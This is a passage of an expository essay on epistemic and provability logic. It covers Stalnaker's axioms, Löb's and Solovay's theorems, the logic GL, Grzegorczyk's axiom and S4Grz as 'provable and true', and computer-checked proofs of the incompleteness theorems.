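For the left-to-right direction, suppose Bφ. Strong belief gives BKφ, and consistency then gives ¬B¬Kφ. Since the agent believes everything it knows, ¬K¬Kφ follows. For the other direction, suppose ¬Bφ. The agent then knows that it does not believe φ. Since knowledge implies belief, it can deduce that it does not know φ, so K¬Kφ. Hence ¬K¬Kφ implies Bφ.

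The extra axiom of S4.2 is derived as follows. Suppose ¬K¬Kφ. By the equivalence, the agent believes φ, so by consistency it does not believe ¬φ. Applying the equivalence to ¬φ then gives K¬K¬φ. Conversely, all of Stalnaker's axioms follow from S4.2 and the equivalence.

Knowledge in this system is still more than true belief. Take three worlds in a row, each of which can access itself and every later world, and let p be false only at the middle one. At the last world the agent knows p. At the first world the agent believes p, because it cannot rule out that it knows p, and p is true there. But the agent does not know p at the first world, because it cannot rule out the middle world.

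Adding negative introspection for knowledge would eliminate the distinction between knowledge and belief. Negative introspection is equivalent to ¬K¬Kφ → Kφ, and the left side is now Bφ. The agent would therefore know everything it believed, and none of its beliefs could be false. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann pointed out a collapse of this kind in 1986. Stalnaker rejects negative introspection and accepts positive introspection only provisionally.

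The strong-belief axiom is the most controversial. People believe many things, such as that it will probably rain tomorrow, without believing that they know them. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge*, interpret Stalnaker's B as subjective certainty, which makes the axiom easier to accept but narrows what the system describes. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) argues instead that the axioms seem plausible only because we switch between two senses of knowledge, one based on the evidence an agent has and the other on the evidence it could get.

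### Logical omniscience

Every system from T to S5 implies that the agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. If φ → ψ is a theorem, necessitation gives K(φ → ψ), and distribution then gives Kφ → Kψ. An agent that knows the axioms of PA therefore knows every theorem of PA.

Hintikka (1989) called the assumption of omniscience obviously mistaken and acknowledged that it seems to be a grave objection to his approach. In his 1962 book, he had responded by reinterpreting the logic as a description of what is implicit in a person's knowledge. If someone knows the axioms of a theory but denies a distant consequence of them, Hintikka called the denial "indefensible" instead of calling the person inconsistent, which suggests irrationality or dishonesty. Critics replied that "indefensible" faults the statement, when the cause is the person's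 limited ability to reason.

A later approach adds *impossible worlds*, at which the laws of logic can fail. Suppose a student knows the axioms of PA but has not worked out that there are infinitely many primes. We can add a world at which the axioms are true but there is a largest prime. The student has not noticed the contradiction, so she cannot rule this world out and therefore does not know that there are infinitely many primes. But if anything can be true at an impossible world, no interesting principle about knowledge holds. One then has to restrict the impossible worlds to recover the principles one wants.

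*Awareness logic*, which Fagin and Halpern introduced in 1987, keeps the ordinary worlds but treats Kφ as *implicit* knowledge. Explicit knowledge of φ requires both implicit knowledge of φ and awareness of φ. An agent can be aware of some sentences without being aware of all their consequences, so the student can be aware of the axioms but not of the theorem about primes. This avoids omniscience for explicit knowledge, but the logic does not explain why the agent is aware of some sentences and not others.

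The machines in this field are omniscient by definition, but only when judged by the complete, infinite list of sentences they print. At any given moment, a machine has printed finitely many sentences and has infinitely many consequences still to print.

Arithmetical truths are usually thought to hold in every possible world. If so, an agent whose worlds were all genuinely possible would know every arithmetical truth, but no program can list exactly those truths. The "worlds" in a model of a machine's knowledge must therefore include descriptions that are logically consistent but arithmetically false.

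### Why an arithmetical machine cannot have negative introspection

Gettier's Smith lacks negative introspection because he has a false belief. A sound machine cannot have negative introspection either, even though it has no false beliefs.

Suppose a sound machine knows the axioms of PA, and let Kφ mean that φ is on the machine's list. Suppose also that the machine has negative introspection, meaning that whenever φ is not on the list, ¬Kφ is on it.

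1. For every sentence φ, either φ or ¬Kφ is on the list. If φ is missing, negative introspection puts ¬Kφ there.
2. They are never both on the list. If φ is on the list, ¬Kφ is false, and a sound machine lists no false sentences.
3. We can therefore find out whether any given φ is on the list. We run the machine and wait until it prints φ or ¬Kφ. One of them must appear after a finite time, and whichever it is gives the answer.
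4. Now let φ be the arithmetical sentence "program n halts when given the number n". If program n does halt, PA can prove this by checking the steps of the computation, so the sentence is on the list. If it does not halt, the sentence is false, so a sound machine never lists it.
5. The method in step 3 would therefore tell us, for every n, whether program n halts when given its own number. No program can do this, so the machine does not have negative introspection.

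A sound machine cannot list negative introspection as one of its own axioms, because it lists only truths and the proof shows that this axiom is not true of such a machine.

The machine also fails in this way for infinitely many programs. These programs never halt on their own number, and the machine does not know that they halt and does not know that it lacks this knowledge. If there were only finitely many, we could write their answers into a program by hand and use the waiting method for all the others. That program would then decide whether any given program halts on its own number, which is impossible.

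Positive introspection avoids this obstacle because whenever a sentence is on the list, PA can prove that it is. A machine that correctly identifies Kφ with "⌜φ⌝ is in W_e" can then list Kφ whenever it lists φ. Epistemic arithmetic, which adds K to PA, therefore uses the axioms of S4 rather than S5. Formal provability in PA follows a different logic, GL, which does not include factivity.

S5 remains useful for systems with finitely many states, such as a simple computer network. If one computer sends a message over an unreliable connection and receives no reply, its memory is the same whether the message arrived or got lost. Let R relate two states of the network for a given computer exactly when that computer's memory is the same in both. Then R is an equivalence relation, and all the axioms of S5 hold. The sender does not know that the message arrived. This is true in every state that matches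 its memory, so it knows that it does not know. An engineer can check this by going through the states, and the computer does not have to prove anything.

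## The logic of formal provability

Kripke models give rules for K without specifying how an agent comes to know anything. For a machine that lists theorems, one natural reading of "the machine knows φ" is "the machine can prove φ". Gödel considered such a reading in a short 1933 note. He translated intuitionistic logic, in which asserting a statement requires having a proof of it, into the modal system now called S4, and read □ as "provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* treats this note as one of the field's two starting points, alongside the study of what mathematical theories can prove about themselves.

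Gödel also observed that S4 is wrong if □ means "provable in this particular formal system" and the system contains arithmetic. In S4, factivity gives □φ → φ for every φ, and necessitation then gives □(□φ → φ). If φ is a contradiction ⊥, such as 0 = S0, this becomes □(□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □¬□⊥ because A → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬A. S4 therefore implies that the system proves its own consistency, but by the second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind does.

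Logicians still had to find a notion of proof that does obey S4, and to find the logic that formal provability obeys. S4Grz (the logic of "provable and true") and the logic of proofs both address the first problem. Logicians solved the second in the 1970s.

### The derivability conditions

Let Prov(x) be the arithmetical formula "some number encodes a proof in PA of formula number x", and let □φ abbreviate Prov(⌜φ⌝). In 1955 Martin Löb picked out three facts about Prov, now called the *derivability conditions*. They replaced a more complicated list that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had published in 1939. For all sentences φ and ψ:

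- *Necessitation:* if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- *Distribution:* PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- *Positive introspection:* PA proves □φ → □□φ.

Necessitation holds because PA can check any given proof. Distribution holds because joining proofs of φ → ψ and φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ, and PA can prove that this always works.

Positive introspection takes the most work to prove. PA itself must prove that if any proof of φ exists, then PA can prove that one exists. The usual method is to show that, for every sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical test", PA proves that if the sentence is true, then it is provable. This covers □φ, which means that some number encodes a proof of φ.

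All three conditions have counterparts in S4. Only factivity is missing from the list.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H for which PA proves H ↔ □H. At first sight H could be true and provable or false and unprovable, and neither option leads to a contradiction. Löb showed that H is provable, by proving something more general:

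*Löb's theorem.* If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

For the proof, apply the diagonal lemma to the formula Prov(x) → φ. This gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), from line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by necessitation.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by distribution.
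5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 4 by distribution.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by positive introspection.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by assumption.
9. □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by necessitation.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Henkin's question is now easy to answer. PA proves □H → H, so it proves H.

The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which uses a sentence such as "if this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese". If we replace "provable" with "true" throughout, line 8 becomes "if φ is true, then φ". This seems undeniable for every φ, so the argument would prove that the moon is made of cheese. In the original proof, line 8 is the assumption "if φ is provable, then φ". PA can prove this for some sentences and not for others, and the argument shows that it can do so only when it can prove φ itself.

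### What a consistent machine cannot prove

The second incompleteness theorem is Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of φ. If PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, then PA proves ⊥. But □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. So if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

The argument also applies to any machine that proves the axioms of PA and describes its own theorems with a predicate that meets the derivability conditions. Adding ¬□⊥ to PA as an axiom gives a stronger machine that proves PA consistent, but the new machine cannot prove its own consistency.

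One can also add the opposite axiom, □⊥. If PA is consistent, the resulting machine is consistent too, because PA cannot refute □⊥. Yet it proves that PA is inconsistent and, since it contains PA, that it is inconsistent itself. A machine's proof of its own inconsistency therefore does not show that it is inconsistent.

The sentence □φ → φ is called the *reflection principle* for φ. If a machine is sound, all its reflection principles are true. By Löb's theorem, however, the machine can prove the reflection principle for φ only if it can prove φ. For example, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" only if it can prove the conjecture itself. A machine that proved □φ → φ for every φ would prove every sentence, so no consistent machine can do this. Variants of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length give similar results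 for machines with limited resources.

Consistency is the reflection principle for ⊥, and it implies some of the others. Suppose that a consistent machine proves Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and the machine could prove this by checking the number. It would then have proved both the conjecture and its negation. Consistency therefore guarantees that if the machine proves that all numbers pass a mechanical test, they do. It gives no such guarantee for claims that a number with a given property exists. PA with the added axiom □⊥ is consistent, but it proves the false claim that some number encodes a proof of 0 = S0 in PA.

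A machine that proves ⊥ proves everything, so a machine that leaves even one sentence unproved is consistent. PA can prove this about itself, so if it proved ¬□φ for any φ, it would also prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine of this kind can therefore never prove, of any sentence, that it does not prove that sentence. Negative introspection thus fails for every unprovable sentence, whereas the halting argument showed only that it fails infinitely often for a sound machine.

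### GL and its frames

PA can also prove Löb's theorem as a statement about itself. For every φ, it proves

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Call this sentence χ. By Löb's theorem, it suffices to show that PA proves □χ → χ. Assume □χ and □(□φ → φ). Positive introspection gives □□(□φ → φ), which together with □χ gives □□φ. Distribution then gives □φ, the consequent of χ, from □□φ and □(□φ → φ).

*GL*, short for Gödel–Löb logic, has this sentence as an axiom. Its other axioms are the tautologies and distribution, and its rules are modus ponens and necessitation. Timothy Smiley first stated Löb's axiom as a modal principle in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics that did not discuss arithmetic.

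Positive introspection follows from these axioms. Let α be φ ∧ □φ. Since □α implies □φ, φ implies □α → α. By necessitation and distribution, □φ implies □(□α → α). Löb's axiom then gives □α, which implies □□φ. Saitou and Noguchi consider the derivation a tedious puzzle, so they made positive introspection an axiom in their computer-checked version.

GL and S4 cannot be consistently combined. If we add factivity to GL and keep necessitation, we get □(□φ → φ) for any φ. Löb's axiom then gives □φ, and factivity gives φ, so the combined system proves everything.

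The two logics also need different Kripke models. S4 requires every world to be accessible from itself. GL requires R to be transitive and *conversely well-founded*, meaning there is no infinite series of worlds w₁, w₂, w₃, … in which each can access the next. No world can then access itself, because repeating it forever would make such a series. Every path eventually reaches a dead end, a world that cannot access any world.

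To see why Löb's axiom holds in these models, suppose that □φ is false at a world w. Then φ is false at some world accessible from w. If φ is also false at a world accessible from that one, we move there and repeat. This must stop at some world v where φ is false but □φ is true, so □φ → φ is false at v. Since accessibility is transitive, v is accessible from w, so □(□φ → φ) is false at w. Thus □(□φ → φ) is false whenever □φ is false, as the axiom requires.

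A model with two worlds, a and b, illustrates the second incompleteness theorem. The only world accessible from a is b, and no world is accessible from b.

| World | Accessible worlds | □⊥ | □¬□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | False | False |
| b | None | True | True |

At b, □φ is true for every φ, including ⊥, because b has no accessible world where φ is false. At a, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at b. So the machine is consistent at a, but it cannot prove its consistency there, because □⊥ is true at b.

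In world b, 0 = S0 is "provable" but false. This is possible because world b corresponds to a number system that satisfies all the axioms of PA but includes extra numbers larger than all of 0, S0, SS0 and so on. One of these extra numbers meets the formal definition of a code for a proof of 0 = S0. It does not encode an actual proof, but PA cannot rule out such numbers.

In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved that GL's theorems are exactly the formulas that are true at every world in every model of this kind. It is enough to check finite models shaped like trees, so a program can decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL by searching trees up to a certain size. No program can decide whether a formula is a theorem of PA.

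### Solovay's two theorems

GL is correct about PA, since PA meets the derivability conditions and proves Löb's axiom. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL also includes every principle about provability that PA can prove.

A *realisation* of a modal formula replaces each letter with an arithmetical sentence and reads □ as Prov. For example, the realisations of □p ∨ □¬p are the statements, one for each arithmetical sentence, that PA proves or refutes that sentence. Solovay's theorem about what PA can prove is:

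GL proves A if and only if PA proves every realisation of A.

The difficult part is to show that if GL does not prove A, then PA fails to prove some realisation of A. By Segerberg's result, A is false at the root of some finite tree. Solovay describes a program that walks through this tree while it checks all the proofs in PA. It starts at an extra position below the root. Whenever it finds a proof that it will not end up at a certain world, and that world is accessible from its current position, it moves there. The program has to refer to its own behaviour, which the recursion theorem allows.

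The program never moves. If it did, it would end up at some world after finding a proof that it would not end up there, and PA would have proved something false. So PA has no proof that the program will not end up at the root, since the program would move there if it found one. The realisation of A replaces each letter p with the sentence "the program ends up at a world where p is true". PA can prove that if the program ends up at the root, this realisation is false. So if PA proved the realisation, it would also prove that the program does not end up at the root, which it cannot do.

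Solovay's theorem lets us use small models to prove results about arithmetic. In a model whose root has access to two other worlds, with p true at one and false at the other, neither □p nor □¬p is true at the root, so GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p. By Solovay's theorem, this formula has a realisation that PA does not prove. PA neither proves nor refutes the arithmetical sentence that replaces p in this realisation, because if PA did either, it could prove that it had. This is another proof of the first incompleteness theorem for PA.

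Solovay's other theorem is about truth. The logic *GLS* has all the theorems of GL as axioms, together with □φ → φ for every φ. Its only rule is modus ponens. For a sound machine,

GLS proves A if and only if every realisation of A is true.

GLS must omit the necessitation rule, because the rule would turn the true sentence □φ → φ into the claim that the machine *proves* □φ → φ. That claim is false whenever φ is unprovable.

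Consistency, ¬□⊥, is a theorem of GLS, because it is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, but it is not a theorem of GL. The statement that the machine does not prove its own inconsistency, ¬□□⊥, is also a theorem of GLS but not of GL.

A formula A is a theorem of GLS exactly when GL proves that A follows from the sentences □B → B, taken for every subformula □B of A. Since GL is decidable, GLS is too, and a program can list the formulas that are theorems of GLS but not of GL. A machine can run this program itself, but it cannot prove that all the listed formulas are true of it, because that would include proving its own consistency.

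GL is the provability logic of many theories besides PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a strength but also a weakness, because GL cannot express differences between these theories, such as whether they have finitely many axioms. An unsound theory, however, can have a different provability logic. For example, PA with the added axiom □⊥ proves its own inconsistency, so its provability logic is GL plus □⊥.

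However, Valery Vardanyan showed in 1986 that if the modal language has quantifiers such as "for every number x", no program can list exactly the principles in that language that PA can prove about its own provability. *Infinitary provability logic* (Mojtahedi, Pakhomov and Soldà, 2026) extends GL to formulas with infinitely many parts joined by "and" or "or". It develops two such systems but leaves open whether they prove the same theorems.

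### Self-reference without self-reference

In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that many fixed points, including Gödel's sentence, are equivalent to sentences that do not refer to themselves.

Let A(p) be a modal formula in which every p is inside a □. The *fixed-point theorem* states that there is a formula B, which does not contain p and whose letters all appear in A(p), such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). Any two formulas with this property are provably equivalent in GL.

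When all the occurrences of p are inside a single box, computing B means replacing the whole boxed part with ⊤, which stands for any tautology, and then substituting the result for p in A(p). For Gödel's sentence, A(p) is ¬□p. Replacing □p with ⊤ gives ¬⊤, which is ⊥, and substituting ⊥ for p gives ¬□⊥. For Henkin's sentence, A(p) is □p, so the same steps give ⊤ and then □⊤, which is a theorem and so equivalent to ⊤.

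| Sentence | Condition | Equivalent without self-reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's | p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ |
| Henkin's | p ↔ □p | ⊤ |
| A sentence equivalent to its own refutability | p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ |
| The sentence ψ in Löb's proof | p ↔ (□p → q) | □q → q |

To check the first row, we need to show that GL proves ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥, or equivalently □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. The left-to-right direction holds because a machine that proves ⊥ proves everything, including its own consistency. The right-to-left direction is Löb's axiom with ⊥ for φ. So Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the statement that the machine is consistent.

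The requirement that p be inside a box is essential. The liar condition, p ↔ ¬p, has no solution. Every sentence is a solution to p ↔ p, which corresponds to "this sentence is true". If provability replaces truth, each condition has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence.

### Smullyan's reasoners

In *Forever Undecided* (1987), a book of puzzles, Raymond Smullyan presents these theorems as stories about people who reason about their own beliefs. Bφ means "the reasoner believes φ". A reasoner of *type 4* believes all tautologies, and if she believes both φ and φ → ψ, she believes ψ. If she believes φ, she also believes Bφ. She also believes that her beliefs follow these rules.

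Suppose such a reasoner visits an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. She believes that these are the rules. A native tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be "the native is a knight". By the rules of the island, she believes k ↔ ¬Bk. Suppose she also believes that she is consistent. She can then reason as follows:

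1. "If I ever believe k, I will believe that I believe it, so I will believe Bk."
2. "I will also believe ¬Bk, because it follows from k."
3. "I would then be inconsistent. But I am consistent, so I will never believe k."
4. "That is what the native told me, so the native is a knight."

She now believes k. She therefore believes Bk, but she has already concluded ¬Bk, so she is inconsistent. She may have been consistent before, but believing in her own consistency made her inconsistent.

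If we read B as □, then k is Gödel's sentence and the story is a proof of the second incompleteness theorem. A real visitor could escape the conclusion by doubting the rules of the island or failing to notice what she believes. A machine that contains PA cannot avoid the equivalence k ↔ ¬□k, because the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence k for which the machine proves it.

Löb's theorem also has a version on the island. Suppose the reasoner believes that a medical treatment will work if she believes it will. A native tells her, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, the treatment will work." The native's remark corresponds to ψ, and by following the twelve-line proof she comes to believe that the treatment will work, without needing any medical evidence.

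Smullyan calls a reasoner *modest* if she believes Bφ → φ only when she already believes φ. By Löb's theorem, every type 4 reasoner is modest if the sentences needed for the proof are available to her. He calls a reasoner *queer* if she wrongly believes that she is inconsistent, as does PA with the added axiom □⊥.

### Checking the theorems by computer

Proofs of the second incompleteness theorem often leave out the proof that a particular Prov meets the derivability conditions, but a computer-checked proof has to include it. In September 2026, Saitou and Noguchi published a report on their Lean proofs of both incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem, the fixed-point theorem and both of Solovay's theorems. They finished the incompleteness theorems in September 2024 and Solovay's theorem about what PA can prove in April 2025. They used no AI-generated code for these results, but did use AI help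 for some other proofs in modal and provability logic.

Computer-checked proofs of Gödel's theorems date back to Natarajan Shankar in 1986. Earlier computer-checked proofs of the second theorem either assumed some of the necessary facts or replaced arithmetic with a theory of finite sets. As far as Saitou and Noguchi know, theirs is the first complete one carried out entirely in arithmetic, and nobody had previously checked Solovay's theorems by computer.

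The main difficulty was that the proof seemed to need a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean. To avoid writing out formal derivations at the middle level, Saitou and Noguchi showed that the required statements are true in every structure that satisfies a weak theory of arithmetic. By Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his incompleteness theorems, that theory then proves them.

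They also checked a result about the length of proofs. For any number N, there is a sentence R equivalent to "R has no proof with a code below N". A sound machine can prove R by checking that no code below N belongs to a proof of R, but every proof of R has a code of at least N. An idealised machine therefore "knows" R, although no physical computer could print a proof of it if N is large enough.

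Saitou and Noguchi have not yet checked a stronger version of Solovay's theorem, in which one realisation works for all formulas at once. For a theory whose axioms a program can list but perhaps not decide, they have checked the second incompleteness theorem only for the consistency of an equivalent theory with a reorganised list of axioms.

### Which conditions the second theorem needs

The second incompleteness theorem depends on which formula a machine uses to express provability. A sentence φ is *Rosser-provable*, after J. Barkley Rosser, if it has a proof and no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code than that proof. If PA is consistent, a sentence is Rosser-provable exactly when it is provable. Yet PA can prove that 0 = S0 is not Rosser-provable, because PA proves 0 ≠ S0 and can verify that none of the finitely many codes smaller than that proof's code belongs to a proof of 0 = S0.

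This does not contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA proves only that any proof of 0 = S0 would have a larger code than some proof of 0 ≠ S0, not that 0 = S0 has no proof. The Rosser predicate must fail at least one of the derivability conditions, since otherwise the theorem would apply to it.

Kurahashi (2025), in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, shows that the usual conditions are stronger than necessary. In the proof that a machine cannot prove ¬□⊥, two weaker principles can replace distribution:

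- *Equivalence:* if the machine proves φ ↔ ψ, it proves □φ ↔ □ψ.
- *Conjunction:* the machine proves (□φ ∧ □ψ) → □(φ ∧ ψ).

The proof uses Gödel's sentence G, for which the machine proves G ↔ ¬□G. If □G holds, then □¬□G follows by equivalence and □□G by positive introspection. These combine by conjunction into □(□G ∧ ¬□G), which is □⊥ by equivalence. The machine therefore proves □G → □⊥. If it could also prove ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and hence G. It would then prove □G by necessitation, which contradicts ¬□G.

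Kurahashi also proves that these principles are weaker. Some provability predicates satisfy equivalence, conjunction and positive introspection but not distribution, so the new proof covers predicates that the usual proof does not.

The required conditions also depend on how one states consistency. One can use ¬□⊥ or the statement that no sentence is provable together with its negation. These are equivalent for the standard Prov but can differ for other predicates. In earlier work, Kurahashi showed that several sets of conditions make the statement about negations unprovable but do not guarantee that ¬□⊥ is unprovable. He therefore views the second incompleteness theorem as a collection of theorems, each with its own conditions and its own statement of consistency.

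## Knowledge as proof together with truth

Formal provability is a poor stand-in for knowledge because it lacks factivity. The simplest repair is to write the missing truth into the definition:

Kφ = □φ ∧ φ.

Under this definition, the machine knows φ if it can prove φ and φ is true. Nogina (2008) calls this *strong provability* in *Logic of Strong Provability and Explicit Proofs*. It resembles the last definition in the *Theaetetus*, true judgement with an account, except that a formal proof serves as both the judgement and the account.

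K is only an abbreviation here. To read a formula containing K as a statement about PA, one replaces each KA with □A ∧ A until no K is left. For example, K¬Kp becomes □¬(□p ∧ p) ∧ ¬(□p ∧ p).

### GL proves the axioms of S4

Under this translation every axiom of S4 turns into a theorem of GL, and the necessitation rule holds as well:

- *Factivity.* Kφ → φ becomes (□φ ∧ φ) → φ, which is a tautology.
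- *Distribution.* Suppose K(φ → ψ) and Kφ. The boxed halves are □(φ → ψ) and □φ, which give □ψ by distribution in GL. The unboxed halves are φ → ψ and φ, which give ψ. Together these are Kψ.
- *Positive introspection.* Suppose Kφ, so that □φ and φ both hold. GL gives □□φ, and this combines with □φ into □(□φ ∧ φ), which is □Kφ. Since Kφ holds by assumption, we have both halves of KKφ.
- *Necessitation.* If GL proves φ, it also proves □φ by its own necessitation rule, and therefore □φ ∧ φ.

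The machine knows that whatever it knows is true. It proves factivity, Kφ → φ, because this is a tautology, and necessitation then gives K(Kφ → φ). Applying necessitation to factivity ruled out S4 for formal provability, but it is harmless for K.

This knowledge does not require the machine to trust its own proofs. To trust its proofs of φ, the machine would have to know that □φ → φ, and GL proves that K(□φ → φ) is equivalent to Kφ. K(□φ → φ) implies Kφ because Löb's axiom turns □(□φ → φ) into □φ, and the unboxed conjunct, □φ → φ, then gives φ. The machine therefore knows that its proofs of φ are reliable only when it already knows φ.

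The machine knows some facts about its own ignorance but not others. It proves ¬K⊥, since K⊥ contains ⊥ as a conjunct, so it knows that it does not know a contradiction. It also knows that it does not know that it is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, which PA can prove, a consistent machine has no proof of ¬□⊥, so the machine can prove that □¬□⊥ and ¬□⊥ do not both hold. Negative introspection fails for the sentence □⊥, "I am inconsistent". A sound machine does not know this sentence, because it is false, but it also does not know that it does not know it. GL proves that K□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, so the machine would have to know its own consistency.

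### Grzegorczyk's axiom

"Provable and true" obeys one principle that S4 does not contain, named after the Polish logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk:

K(K(φ → Kφ) → φ) → φ.

This formula is hard to interpret directly, but its effect is clear in Kripke models. In a model for GL, no world can access itself. Kφ is true at a world w when φ is true at w and at every world accessible from w. So K behaves like an ordinary knowledge operator in the model we get by also letting each world access itself. Accessibility in the new model is reflexive and transitive, as S4 requires, but two different worlds can never access each other, because that would have required an endless loop in the original model.

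S4 allows such pairs. Suppose worlds u and v can each access themselves and each other, and p is true only at v. At v, p is true and Kp is false, so p → Kp is false there, and K(p → Kp) is false at both worlds. The conditional K(p → Kp) → p is then true at both, which makes K(K(p → Kp) → p) true at u. But p is false at u, so Grzegorczyk's axiom fails there.

In a finite model without such pairs, the axiom always holds. Suppose φ is false at w. Starting from w, we can move through accessible worlds where φ is false until we reach a world v from which no other such world is accessible. At every other world accessible from v, φ and Kφ are both true, and at v, φ → Kφ is true because φ is false. So K(φ → Kφ) is true at v. Since φ is false there, the conditional K(φ → Kφ) → φ fails at v, and K of that conditional therefore fails at w.

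The logic S4Grz adds Grzegorczyk's axiom to S4. Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2026), in *Growing HOLMS*, checked by computer that this axiom, with distribution and necessitation, already yields S4's other two axioms, factivity and positive introspection. To derive factivity, since φ implies K(φ → Kφ) → φ, Kφ implies K(K(φ → Kφ) → φ), and Grzegorczyk's axiom then gives φ.

In the 1970s and 1980s Alexander Kuznetsov and Alexei Muravitsky, Robert Goldblatt, and George Boolos proved that S4Grz is exactly the logic of "provable and true":

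S4Grz proves A if and only if GL proves the translation of A.

One direction amounts to checking that GL proves the translations of S4Grz's axioms. For the other, suppose S4Grz does not prove A. Then A is false at some world in a finite model of the kind just described. If we delete each world's access to itself, we get a model for GL in which the translation of A is false at the same world, so GL does not prove the translation. By Solovay's theorem, it follows that S4Grz proves A if and only if PA proves every arithmetical sentence that results from A when we read K as "provable and true".

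Bilotta and colleagues also wrote a program based on the theorem. Given a formula of S4Grz, the program translates it and searches for a proof of the translation in GL. If the search fails, the program builds a GL model in which the translation is false. It then makes each world accessible from itself, which gives a model in which the original formula is false.

Solovay needed two logics for □, GL for what the machine can prove about its proofs and GLS for what is true of them. K needs only one, because GL and GLS prove exactly the same translated formulas, a result included in Saitou and Noguchi's Lean proofs. We can see why by adding a copy of the root below a GL model, with the same letters true. A formula with □ can have a different truth value at the copy than at the root. For example, □⊥ is true at a world with no accessible worlds but false at a copy placed below it. A formula in which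 every □ comes from K has the same truth value at both, because the copy only adds another world just like the root to those that K depends on. GLS describes what remains true as we add such copies without end, so it agrees with GL on these formulas. The agreement covers general principles but not individual sentences. For example, "I do not know that I am inconsistent" is still true and unprovable.

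### The link with intuitionistic logic

Gödel's 1933 translation of intuitionistic logic into S4 puts K in front of every letter, implication and negation. J. C. C. McKinsey and Tarski later proved that a formula is provable in intuitionistic logic exactly when its translation is provable in S4. *Monadic Intuitionistic and Modal Logics Admitting Provability Interpretations* (Bezhanishvili, Brantley and Ilin, 2023) credits Leo Esakia with showing that S4Grz is the largest extension of S4 for which this equivalence also holds. S4Grz translates into GL, which describes provability in PA, so intuitionistic logic can be interpreted in terms of ordinary arithmetical proof.

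Intuitionists reject the law of excluded middle, p ∨ ¬p, as a general law because for some statements we may have neither a proof nor a refutation. The interpretation translates the law as Kp ∨ K¬Kp. If p is □⊥, a sound machine does not know p, and it does not know that it does not know p. Both disjuncts are then false, so the translated law fails, even though p ∨ ¬p itself is a theorem of PA.

This match breaks down once formulas contain quantifiers such as "for every x". Even with a single variable, GL proves the translation of Casari's formula, while S4Grz does not prove its own version. Bezhanishvili and colleagues showed that adding Casari's formula to the one-variable versions of intuitionistic logic and S4Grz restores the chain of translations. But the amended intuitionistic logic then also proves Kuroda's formula, ∀x¬¬P(x) → ¬¬∀xP(x). Arend Heyting, who first axiomatised intuitionistic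 logic, considered the fact that this formula is not derivable one of that logic's most striking features. So the provability interpretation supports intuitionistic reasoning about whole sentences, but with quantifiers it supports a logic that Heyting would not have accepted as intuitionistic.

### The same sentences under different laws

Including truth in the definition can seem redundant, because for a sound machine "provable" and "provable and true" apply to exactly the same sentences. Brent Meeker raised a similar worry with Bruno Marchal on a mailing list in 2005, asking how "true" differs from "provable" if a formal system has no outside facts to make its sentences true.

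In his reply, *Re: Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, Marchal (2005) appealed to the incompleteness theorems. For a sound machine, □φ ↔ Kφ is true for every φ, but to prove it the machine would have to prove □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it can do this only if it proves φ. If φ is ⊥, then □φ and Kφ are both false. The machine can trivially prove ¬K⊥, but it cannot prove ¬□⊥, which states its own consistency. Replacing K⊥ with □⊥ therefore turns the true sentence □¬K⊥ into the false sentence □¬□⊥.

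This answers Meeker without relying on facts outside arithmetic, because PA's proofs alone determine which equivalences PA proves. It also explains how one set of sentences can have two logics, because GL and S4Grz give what the machine can establish under two different descriptions of that set.

Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, considers another description, "provable and consistent", □φ ∧ ¬□¬φ, which he calls betting on φ. For a sound machine, this again picks out the provable sentences, but it does not even obey necessitation. If φ is a tautology, "φ is provable and consistent" is equivalent to the machine's consistency, so the machine cannot prove it.

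### Why no paradox follows

The operator Kφ, defined as □φ ∧ φ, obeys S4 inside arithmetic but avoids the knower paradox, which starts from a sentence D with D ↔ K¬D. The diagonal lemma cannot supply this D, because it applies only to formulas with one free variable and □φ ∧ φ does not give us one. The first half is Prov(⌜φ⌝), which mentions φ by its number, so we can replace the number with a variable x. The second half is φ itself. To put a variable there, we would need a formula True(x) such that True(⌜φ⌝) is equivalent to φ for every sentence φ, and Tarski's theorem rules this out.

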